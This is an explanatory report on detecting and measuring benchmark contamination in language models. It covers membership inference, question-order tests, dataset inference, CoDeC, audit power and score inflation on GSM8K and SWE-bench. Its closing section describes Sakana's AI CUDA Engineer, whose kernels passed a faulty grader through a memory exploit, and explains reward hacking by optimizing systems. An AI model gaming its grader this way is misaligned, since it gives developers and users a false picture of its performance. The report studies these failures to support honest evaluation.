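Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that these attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this to models passing over enormous datasets only a few times, so that a single text leaves little trace, and to unseen texts often overlapping heavily with seen ones. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did somewhat better with a compute-intensive method that trains many comparison models, but the AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

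Boilerplate also causes false alarms, because a model gives a standard payment clause a high probability whether or not it was trained on the invoice that contains the clause. One correction divides the model's loss on the text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, by the text's size after ordinary file compression.

Detection methods can miss test questions that a model was trained on in translation. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, 2026) trained four models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, the broad knowledge test. All four then did better on the English originals, yet a refined version of Min-K% did worse than chance at identifying the exposed questions.

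### The published order of the questions

Oren and colleagues found a trace much harder to explain innocently. If a benchmark's makers shuffle the questions before publishing them, no order is more natural than any other, so a model that has never seen the file should, on average, assign the published order no higher probability than a random one. A model that trained on the file may assign it a higher probability because it has learned which question follows which.

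In the simplest version of the test, the investigator computes the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for 99 random orders. If the published order comes out on top, the p-value is 1/100. To reach smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues cut the file into about 50 blocks of consecutive questions. For each block they compute

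s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders),

and then test whether the average of s over all blocks is greater than zero. The method requires token probabilities but no access to the training data.

Researchers checked the detection method by training a model with 1.4 billion weights on data that included ten test sets, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. The method caught all seven sets that appeared ten times or more and none of the three that appeared once. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. The researchers found little sign of contamination when they applied the method to public models. Mistral-7B had a p-value of 0.001 on a science test, but this was one of about thirty results. Chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low in a group of that size about 3% of the time.

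False alarms arise when a file's questions aren't in random order. The file may number them, sort them by topic or put duplicates side by side, and any competent model will then assign a higher probability to the published order. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged one of two control models that could not have seen them: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and a model trained only on medical papers.

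This makes other positive results hard to interpret. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to small open models and several multilingual benchmarks, and flagged every model except one. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps them together, the passage becomes much easier to predict the second time it appears, even for a model that was never trained on the file. Benchmark makers could remove the problem by shuffling their questions and announcing it.

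The order test also detects only verbatim copies in the original order, so it would miss questions that someone reshuffled before training on them.

### Dataset inference

An investigator may be able to detect training exposure by pooling a thousand questions, even when the signal from one question is too weak to show whether the model saw it. Suppose seen questions score on average only 0.1 standard deviations higher than unseen ones. With 100 questions of each kind, the gap is about 0.7 standard errors and can't be distinguished from noise. With 1,000 of each, it is about 2.2 standard errors. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) likewise concluded that methods for detecting training data work on language models only when the tester has many documents.

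Maini and colleagues built their method, dataset inference, on this idea. The investigator needs token probabilities, a suspect set of texts, and a reference set of the same kind that the model certainly hasn't seen. The first step is to compute many scores like Min-K% for every text. The investigator uses half of each set to learn which scores separate the two sets, combines those scores into one number, and then tests on the other halves whether the suspect texts look more familiar than the reference texts. On parts of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, the p-values were below 0.1 for every set the model had trained on and above 0.5 whenever both sets were unseen.

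The test's reliability depends on how closely the reference set matches the suspect questions. Suppose the model has seen neither set, but the suspect questions score 0.2 standard deviations higher solely because they are worded more simply. With 1,000 questions in each set, that gap is about 4.5 standard errors, which would be strong but false evidence of contamination. Adding more questions of the same kind makes the false alarm more certain.

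*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version of dataset inference that works without token probabilities, but the method excludes cases where the developer trained on fewer than half of the texts. The method therefore would not cover a leak of a few dozen questions from a large benchmark.

### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC, which needs no reference set. Suppose an investigator shows a model one of Tallow's test invoices before asking it to predict the words of another. If the test is unfamiliar, the model can use the layout and vocabulary of the first invoice to predict the second more easily. If the model has memorized the test, the first invoice adds nothing new and may disturb its recall. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items whose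 average token probability falls when another item from the same test precedes them.

Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning sign that a model has seen the test. In their experiments, the scores separated seen from unseen collections almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. But a model can also score high because it trained on closely related material. After they fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, it scored high on other MMLU questions it had not seen. A high score may therefore show that a model knows a type of test well, but not whether it has seen the actual questions. Unseen collections of very varied texts can also reach 60%, so Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models on the same test.

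A variant published in November 2026 needs no token probabilities. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ask the model for the next token with and without extra examples, and record whether the examples turn a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse. Only about a tenth of positions change, so they check 16 promising positions per document, and a hundred documents take 3,200 queries. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the method detected 89% of the collections the model had seen, compared with 70% for CoDeC. But the unseen collections were newer than the seen ones, the weakness Maini and colleagues exposed in earlier work. Lau and colleagues answer that a difference in subject matter can hardly explain why helpful examples make predictions worse. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the method can distinguish a benchmark's test split from its training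 split.

Another black-box approach checks whether a model gives identical answers to the same problem in separate sessions. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tried this on only nine programming problems, with five sessions for each, and took identical solutions as a sign of recall. An easy bug with one obvious fix would also produce identical solutions.

### A reliability study

Most of these methods did well in their developers' experiments. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (June 2026), Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert tested three of them under conditions closer to a real investigation. They used 25 models with up to 27 billion weights, 21 of them fine-tuned to follow instructions, and knew which data had been used in training. The three methods were dataset inference, CoDeC and post-hoc dataset inference, in which a language model writes an artificial reference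 set when no natural one exists.

Of 335 evaluations, 201 (60%) gave the correct answer. The table below totals the published results by method, counting inconclusive CoDeC scores as not correct.

| Method | Pythia models, text from the Pile | OLMo 2, three benchmarks | Medical models | Polish models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 | 47 of 66 | 105 of 144 (73%) |
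| Post-hoc dataset inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not run | not run | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 | 35 of 66 | 71 of 144 (49%) |

Some of the correct answers are weak evidence that a method can detect training data. On the Pile, CoDeC flagged all 32 sets, half of which the models had trained on, so it was right half the time without distinguishing those sets from the rest. For OLMo 2, the model had trained on the data in only three of the 18 combinations of model and data, which were the GSM8K training split at each of three model sizes. Always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 15 cases, more than either dataset inference or CoDeC.

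The OLMo 2 results also show that a mismatched reference set can cause false positives. At all three model sizes, dataset inference correctly flagged the GSM8K training split, but it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, although OLMo 2 had not trained on either. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two splits of a benchmark can differ in difficulty, style or construction, so one split makes a poor reference for the other. Since the method flagged every training split, whether or not OLMo 2 had trained on it, a flag on a training split had a likelihood ratio of 1.

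With little compute, an investigator can train a simple classifier to tell the suspect set from the reference set using only their text, without any output from the suspect model. If the classifier succeeds, the two sets differ in ways that have nothing to do with the suspect model's training.

With small benchmarks, the methods made the opposite error and missed data the models had trained on. Post-hoc dataset inference had only 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile to learn from, and its artificial texts were so poor that a classifier could easily tell them from real ones. That difference hid any sign of training, and the method missed all 16 sets the models had trained on. When Zarzecki and colleagues used artificial texts from a generator trained on nearly the full data, the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Real benchmarks seldom offer that much text. Ordinary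 dataset inference also missed most of the Polish models' fine-tuning data, which came in sets of 1,150 to 1,600 examples.

They also tried the methods on commercial models whose training data are not fully public. Dataset inference flagged the GSM8K training split for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 but not for Google's Gemma 3, so they infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on it. The error rates in the table make this weak evidence. A positive result for the other two would not show misconduct, because developers are free to use a training split.

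### How large a leak an audit can miss

A benchmark can leak partially into training data. If 50 of a test's 500 questions leaked, the other 450 dilute the evidence of the leak. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (August 2026), Shihab, Akter and Sharma work out how large a leak has to be before an audit is likely to detect it.

Three quantities matter. The exposed fraction, α, is the share of the benchmark's questions that the model saw in training. The number of questions the investigator checks is m. The efficacy, e, measures how well the detector's score separates seen from unseen questions:

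e = (average score of seen questions − average score of unseen questions) / (standard deviation of unseen questions' scores).

An efficacy of 0.5 means that seen questions score, on average, half a standard deviation higher than unseen ones. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC is about 0.64, which is realistic for current methods.

When a fraction α of the questions is exposed, the average score of the whole test rises by αe standard deviations. The standard error of an average over m questions is 1/√m standard deviations, so the rise amounts to αe√m standard errors. To keep false alarms to 5%, the investigator reports contamination only if the average is at least 1.645 standard errors above the clean level. To have an 80% chance of clearing that threshold, the true rise must exceed it by another 0.84 standard errors. The two add up to about 2.486, which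 gives the smallest fraction the audit can reliably detect:

α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m).

With e = 0.5 and m = 500, α is 2.486/(0.5 × √500), or about 0.22. The audit therefore has an 80% chance of detecting a leak of 111 of the 500 questions. That chance falls for smaller leaks, to about 30% if 50 questions leaked and about 14% if 25 did.

Because m is under a square root, halving the detectable fraction takes four times as many questions. With e still at 0.5, a test of 100 questions can reliably detect only leaks of about 50% or more, while a test of 5,000 can detect leaks of about 7%. If e is 0.1, a 500-question audit can't reach an 80% chance of detection, because its chance of detecting a leak is only about 72% even if every question was in the training data.

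These figures assume that the investigator already knows the model's score on unseen questions. If the investigator has to estimate that score from 500 matched clean questions, the comparison is only as precise as one with 250 questions and a known clean score, and the smallest detectable fraction in the main example rises from 22% to 31%.

The form of a leak affects how easily it can be detected. Shihab and colleagues added SQuAD questions to a small model's training data, four copies of each, and measured how far these questions stood out from unexposed ones. Over five runs, the gap averaged about 1.0 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.7 for paraphrases and 0.4 for copies with scrambled word order. When they added only the answers, they detected no gap.

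The formula is unreliable when m is small. Shihab and colleagues used it to plan audits of nine combinations of model and text in which a fifth of the items had been in the training data. They calculated that 14 to 72 items would give an 80% chance of detection. The actual chance was 61% to 74% in eight cases and 1% in the ninth. In those eight cases, a typical audit needed about 1.7 times as many items as calculated. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the bell-curve approximation is inaccurate in small samples and that their significance test was somewhat too cautious, but they did not separate the two causes.

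Simulating the planned audit on sample data gave better results. The resulting plans detected the leak 79% to 92% of the time in eight cases, and in the ninth the procedure produced no recommended number. The 500-question example is well outside the range where the formula failed so clearly, but the formula's estimates in that range were too optimistic, so it is safer to treat 22% as a best case.

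To estimate e, an investigator needs some questions that were certainly in the model's training data and similar ones that certainly were not. Outsiders seldom have either for a closed model, but they can still apply the formula with several plausible values of e and publish the range of results.

### What "no contamination found" can mean

When an audit finds no test questions in the training data, there may have been none. It is also possible that too few leaked for the audit to notice, or that the model saw them in a form the detector can't recognize, such as an Arabic translation. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that later training can weaken the traces leaked questions leave in a model, although Lau and colleagues found that the signal mostly survived ordinary fine-tuning. An agent may also find the answers during the test itself, for example in the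 version history of a code repository, and even a perfect search of the training data would not detect that.

The weight of a negative result depends on the audit's statistical power. Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% suspicion that 111 of 500 questions leaked. An audit with 80% power and 5% false alarms finds nothing. A leak would produce this result 20% of the time and a clean model 95% of the time, so the suspicion falls to

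0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 8%.

If the suspected leak is only 50 questions, the same audit has 30% power, and the suspicion falls only from 30% to 24%.

A company that reports finding no test questions in its training data should therefore say which detector it used, how many questions it checked, which kinds of copy the detector can recognize and how small a leak it would probably have caught. If nobody has checked, the company can say so on the disclosure form by Angulo and colleagues, which accepts "unknown" as an answer. For Tallow, a defensible statement might be: "We checked whether the training data contained exact copies of our 500 test invoices and detected none. Our method would probably have detected a leak of 111 or more of them."

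## Measuring how much leaked questions raised a score

An audit that finds 111 of Tallow's 500 test invoices in the training data does not by itself show that Tallow's score is misleading, because the effect of the leak depends on how accurately Tallow reads unfamiliar invoices. If it reads 94% of them correctly, it would have read most of the leaked ones correctly anyway, and even perfect recall of all 111 would raise the score by only 111/500 × 6, or about 1.3 percentage points. If it reads 40% correctly, the same leak could raise the score by 111/500 × 60, or about 13 points.

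Score inflation is the part of a test score that would disappear if the model had never seen the test. Outsiders can't measure it directly, because a commercial model rarely has an otherwise identical twin that never saw the questions. They usually compare the model's score on the suspect test with its score on questions it can't have seen:

observed gap = score inflation + difference in difficulty + chance error.

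If the new questions are slightly harder than the old ones, even a model that has seen neither set will show a gap.

### Newly written questions

The best-known comparison of this kind uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, all written by people without help from a language model.

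The researchers worked hard to match GSM1k's difficulty to GSM8K's. They asked for problems with the same spread of solution steps and discarded some so that the sizes of the answers matched too. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets. However, only 14 people took part in the timed test, and models that old solve so few of these problems that their scores could hardly reveal a difference in difficulty.

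Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 questions in each set and an accuracy of 80%, the gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 2-point drop in one model could easily be due to chance, but a drop that recurs throughout a family is less likely to be. Models with inflated scores could still have some ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

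Zhang and colleagues then checked whether models with larger drops also gave higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign of exposure. They found a modest correlation, with some exceptions. One Mistral-based model had a large drop but gave the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave it a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, but they showed almost no drop. Exposure therefore doesn't always raise a score, and developers can inflate one without it, for instance by training on very similar problems or choosing the saved version of a model that does best on the test.

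Even careful matching can produce a harder test. Researchers built a replica of ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs for image recognition, and models scored 11.7 points lower on it. They had matched the two sets on how often people agreed with an image's label. But they estimated this rate from a limited number of people, so some ambiguous photographs got into the replica because the annotators happened to agree. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured agreement again and corrected for the bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained. An investigator who had taken the full 11.7 points as inflation would have overstated the inflation at least threefold.

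### Altered copies of old questions

Changing the names and numbers in existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. After GSM1k, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used this method in *GSM-Symbolic*, turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 variants of each. The models they tested generally did worse on the variants.

New numbers can make a question harder, since 17 × 23 takes more work than 12 × 10. The original hundred questions are also a small sample. A model with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points on them, so a slightly lucky score can look like inflation when the model scores closer to 90% on thousands of variants.

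Another version of the test added a detail that was supposed to be irrelevant, and scores fell dramatically. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, describes a March 2026 rerun on three models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6. The large drop reappeared only when ambiguous questions stayed in the test. For example, if a problem asks for the price of ten crates and mentions that two arrived damaged, a model that gives the price of eight has made a reasonable guess about what the question meant. Its wrong answer is not evidence that it memorized the original problem.

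Altered copies can also make inflation look smaller than it is. If a model has learned the method for solving a leaked question, or an answer that stays the same when the wording changes, the leak will help it with the altered copy too.

### Questions from before and after the training cutoff

A model's training data can't include questions written after its cutoff, the date the data end. Several coding benchmarks therefore keep adding recent bug reports. But old and new questions can also differ in other ways. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, report that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of older bugs, and 17.3% of 110 tasks created after the model's release. The tasks come from different collections that may differ greatly in difficulty, so the gap of nearly 30 points isn't an estimate of how much leaked questions raised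 the score.

A second model with an earlier cutoff can help separate the two. Suppose model A's training data end in December and model B's end the following June.

| Tasks written in | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 50% | 68% |
| July to December | 40% | 50% |

Model B's score falls by 18 points from the earlier tasks to the later ones. Model A can't have seen either group of tasks, and its score still falls by 10, presumably because the later tasks are harder. The 8-point difference is an estimate of how much the leaked questions inflated B's score. This estimate assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model is much stronger than the other.

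### ConStat's reference benchmarks

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) extends this idea to a group of reference models. The method tests every reference model on the suspect benchmark and a similar one, called the reference benchmark. It then fits a curve that converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the suspect one. In the paper's illustration, the suspect benchmark is much harder, so a score of 60% on the reference benchmark corresponds to only 37% on the suspect one. A model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark and 72% on the suspect one therefore has an estimated inflation of 35 points, rather than the 12 found by subtracting one score from the other.

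To judge whether chance could explain the result, the program repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the questions and the reference models.

The choice of reference benchmark determines what kinds of inflation the method can find. Rewording the original questions catches a model that has memorized their exact text. New questions in the same style also catch a model that recognizes reworded copies. A different benchmark for the same skill can catch the most kinds of inflation, but it is also the most likely to differ from the original in ways unrelated to leaks.

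Phi-2, for example, had an estimated inflation of 39 points on GSM8K when MathQA was the reference benchmark. But the testers required single-token answers to MathQA's multiple-choice questions, whereas GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the result, since Phi-2 was a small model trained to reason in steps. MathQA would then have been unusually hard for Phi-2, and a curve fitted to other models could not correct for that.

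ConStat did well when the true inflation was known. Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure the real effect. Using new questions in the same style, ConStat flagged 60 of the 61 models, and its estimates closely tracked the measured effects. For the public model Mistral-7B, it attributed about 8 of the 39 points on GSM8K to inflation.

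ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If they have all gained 10 points from seeing the suspect test, the curve's baseline includes those 10 points, so a model that gained 15 will appear to have gained about 5.

### Training on known doses of test data

Researchers can also train their own comparison models, which differ only in their exposure to a test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Every model took the same test, so its difficulty could not explain why scores differed with the number of copies.

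Models trained on up to ten copies of the problems scored about as poorly as models that had seen none. Scores jumped at around 100 copies. Accuracy fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which shows that the gain came from memorized text. Choosing tokens more randomly also disrupted recall, reducing the score of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect.

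Even a single copy made the solutions more predictable to most of the models than any amount of clean training could, according to the researchers' fitted curves, but it had no visible effect on the number of correct answers. A sensitive detector could therefore find a real leak that hadn't visibly raised the score.

The threshold of about 100 copies should not be applied to commercial models. The largest model in the study had 344 million weights and trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of its training data. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need more than 140,000 copies to reach the same share. However, larger models in the study gained more from the same number of copies.

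In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure on two existing models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Each of 2,048 new programming tasks had four choices. An arbitrary key that did not appear in the task determined the correct choice, so a model that hadn't seen the key could only guess.

For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Singh trained one on the keys for the first half of the tasks and the other on the keys for the second half. Every task therefore had a score with exposure and a score without it, so its difficulty canceled out. If Singh had leaked only one half and compared it with the other, an easier leaked half would have looked like inflation. The table gives the gain from exposure in percentage points.

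| Model and language | Original task | Reworded | Fields renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Accuracy without exposure was about 25%, as expected from guessing. Chance can't easily explain any of the gains, but their size depends partly on Singh's settings, which included repeating each training record 32 times.

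The gains survived rewording here but vanished in the MATH experiment. The two results are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a long solution, and a small change in the problem disrupted this. Singh's altered tasks kept the same key and answer, so a model that had learned the pair could still use it. Real leaks probably include both kinds, so a small drop on reworded questions doesn't prove that leaked questions didn't raise the score.

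### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from bug reports in 12 public Python repositories. A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after engineers screened the problems, and for a while most leading developers advertised their scores on it.

The benchmark's answers were public from the start. Later versions of the repositories contain the fixes, so a developer that trains a model on the current code of Django, a popular web framework, has probably also trained it on the fixes for old Django bugs. Leaving Django out of the training data would make the model worse for the many customers who use Django.

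OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a recall test on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problems and their reference fixes and let it question each of the three models for up to 15 turns. A judge model marked any details in their answers that GPT-5 had not supplied. All three models reproduced some reference fixes or exact details of the tasks. Gemini, for example, recited the description of one bug and its fix when given only the problem's ID number.

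The published examples vary in strength. Claude quoted several lines of code and the comment above them, but the repair only deleted those lines, so an agent working on the bug would have seen them in the old code anyway. OpenAI also didn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall.

Recall doesn't show how many points exposure added to a score. The most useful clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve from the bug report. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the report didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter by that name around version 4.1. If GPT-5.2 needed such knowledge for all 31 problems and solved them in a single run, they account for 6.2 points of its score. Exposure may also have helped on ordinary problems, so the total effect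 could be larger.

The same audit found many faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular implementation detail, such as a function name, and others checked for features missing from the bug report. The 59.4% figure does not represent the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed. The 82 known cases make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

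Faulty tests lower a model's score, and exposure to leaked questions raises it. One model can write a good fix and fail because it didn't use the function name the tests require, while another passes because it remembers the name. Two companies may therefore get similar scores from models with quite different abilities, and subtracting one fixed amount for leaks can't correct the scores.

### Estimates of inflation on SWE-bench

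In September 2026, Chen and colleagues released a more systematic recall test. Human experts split each bug report into pieces, from vague to specific. They first gave a model the problem's ID number and a few of the vaguest pieces, with no access to the code, the fix or the tests. After each answer, they checked whether it contained correct details they had not yet revealed, then either showed the model another piece or asked for something more concrete. They classified the result as no recall, recall of the affected files or names, recall of the logic of the repair, or recall of the actual fix or tests.

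Every model tested showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the problems, and reached the most specific level on more than 18%.

The 65% figure would be easier to interpret with a comparison group of new bugs, because a model can often guess where a bug is. Song cites an earlier study in which models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench problems, but also for up to 53% of problems from outside repositories. Naming the right file is therefore weak evidence of memory, and reproducing the specific lines of a fix is much stronger evidence, at least when the fix isn't obvious.

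To estimate the effect on scores, Chen and colleagues then reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote small parts of it without changing what it did. For instance, "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite".

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
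| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's drop can't be compared with the other models' drops because the researchers tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, rewording the bug report alone lowered scores by at most 2 points, while changing the names alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

The alterations could have made the problems harder in themselves, because a programmer can infer something about what the code does from "QuerySet" but would be misled by "LedgerSuite". To check, Chen and colleagues altered the 110 newer tasks in the same way, and GPT-5.4-mini again solved 17.3%. This result is encouraging, but 17.3% is only about 19 tasks. A proportional drop would have been four or five tasks, and chance could have hidden a drop that small.

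Part of the drop may also reflect ordinary knowledge of Django, which is useful to any customer who works with it. The 6 to 11 points are therefore a better estimate of how much familiarity with these repositories raised the score than of how much leaked test answers did.

*BenchChecker* (2026) instead removes the problems it classifies as contaminated. The scores of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified then fall by up to 11.8% of their value, or about 9 points for a score of 80%. On tasks rated at one to four hours of work, all ten scores fall by more than 20%. But if the removed problems were easier than the rest, scores would fall even if no model had remembered anything.

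### Copied code and the score

If a model has memorized a fix, its solution may closely resemble the original. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, checked for this in their own benchmark, which asks agents to answer questions about code, write tests and reorganize existing programs. For each successful solution, they counted the added lines it shared with the reference solution and divided by the number of distinct added lines in the two combined. Identical solutions would score 1. Two models averaged 0.35 and 0.51 on reorganizing code, and about 0.1 on writing tests. They found no sign that models had copied whole solutions.

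They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model can remember the design of a solution and write it in different words. It is also unclear how similar two independent solutions would be, particularly since most of the reorganizing tasks specify the interface the new code must have.

Copying doesn't necessarily raise a score much. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) had agents write entire programs from a specification, without internet access. They measured the share of 12-token sequences in each result that also appeared in the original public program. Three Claude models each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks. Their success rates on those tasks differed from their rates on the others by −0.6, +9.6 and +5.3 percentage points. With so few tasks, 9.6 points is only about one standard error, so copying could still have helped substantially. However, a model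 can reproduce a lot of the original code and still fail the task.

### Why a lower score on SWE-bench Pro does not measure inflation

OpenAI recommended reporting a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Suppose a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 50% on SWE-bench Pro. At least part of that 30-point gap comes from difficulty rather than inflation, because SWE-bench Pro is much harder and even a model that had never seen either benchmark would score lower on it. Raghavendra and colleagues compared their reorganizing tasks with both benchmarks, and their figures imply that the reference fixes in SWE-bench Pro change roughly 15 times as many lines as those in SWE-bench Verified.

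OpenAI's recall test found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, though it was rarer and milder than in the older benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix. SWE-bench Pro's tests have also needed repairs, which the next section covers. Comparing many models, as ConStat does, could correct for the difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks. But if all the models have seen the older benchmark, the comparison will show only which of them gained unusually much from it.

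### Accident, negligence and intent

When every competitor's model has seen the same public code, exposure is almost no evidence about any one company's honesty. An honest company's model is about as likely to reproduce a Django fix as a dishonest company's, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Investigators need to look at what the company did beyond collecting public code.

An inflated score can be an honest failure if a crawler accidentally gathered the leaked material while collecting repositories for ordinary training, before anyone had reason to think the benchmark was compromised. That defense has become weaker since OpenAI's audit. A company that now advertises a SWE-bench Verified score without checking whether the model recalled the answers, or mentioning the problem, is at least careless. If its own engineers have warned that the score is inflated and it declines to investigate,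 its conduct starts to become reckless.

Competitors' conduct helps show what a careful company could have done without removing Django from the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting the score. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, Anthropic said in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had screened several SWE-bench tests for signs of memorization and excluded the flagged problems from its headline results.

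Showing intent requires evidence that the company took steps that would raise the score but do little for customers. For example, it might exempt this benchmark from a filter it applies to others, or fine-tune its model on the 500 fixes. Outsiders may notice the effect if five rival models lose 6 to 11 points on altered problems and a sixth loses 25. Even then, the sixth model might be larger and memorize more from the same data, or its developer might have trained it heavily on similar bug reports. The company's training records could settle much of this, because they should show how many copies of the fixes were in the training data, at what stage they were used, and who added them.

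## Retracted claims, faulty graders and fabricated data

A model that never saw the test questions beforehand can still get an inflated score if the grader accepts wrong answers. A company that trusts the grader may then advertise the result in good faith.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's basic operations on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a common toolkit. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the system produced many variants of each kernel, logged them and recombined the best.

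Outsiders could run Sakana's kernels themselves. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a reposted TechCrunch story, describes a user known as main_horse who measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had promised a speedup. The user then discovered how the faulty kernel had passed the test. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, blamed a subtle error in Sakana's code.

The grader was supposed to run the PyTorch version, run the new kernel and compare their answers. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark Sakana used, explains how a kernel that does nothing can pass such a test. If the grader reads the kernel's answer from memory that still holds PyTorch's answer, the two match perfectly. Doing nothing also takes almost no time, so the measured speedup is enormous. Sakana described its problem as a "memory exploit" that had let the system avoid the correctness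 check in a number of cases.

Within days, Sakana published a correction, which is preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*. The company credited main_horse, disclosed that the system had found other exploits, and said it had strengthened the grader. It wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers." In September it released a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which includes examples of kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times and a new benchmark meant to prevent such results.

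Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels is still useful. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest kernel marked correct and moved on to the next if it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch. This would have been impossible if Sakana had published only its average speedup.

### How an optimizing system misleads its developer

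A system that generates thousands of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones will exploit a flaw in its grader as readily as it makes real improvements. Researchers call this reward hacking. If one candidate in 1,000 happens to exploit a flaw, there is a 95% chance that at least one in 3,000 will. A kernel that skips the computation is faster than any kernel that does it, so the system keeps the fake and bases later candidates on it. The developer sees the score rise, as it would if the system were working.

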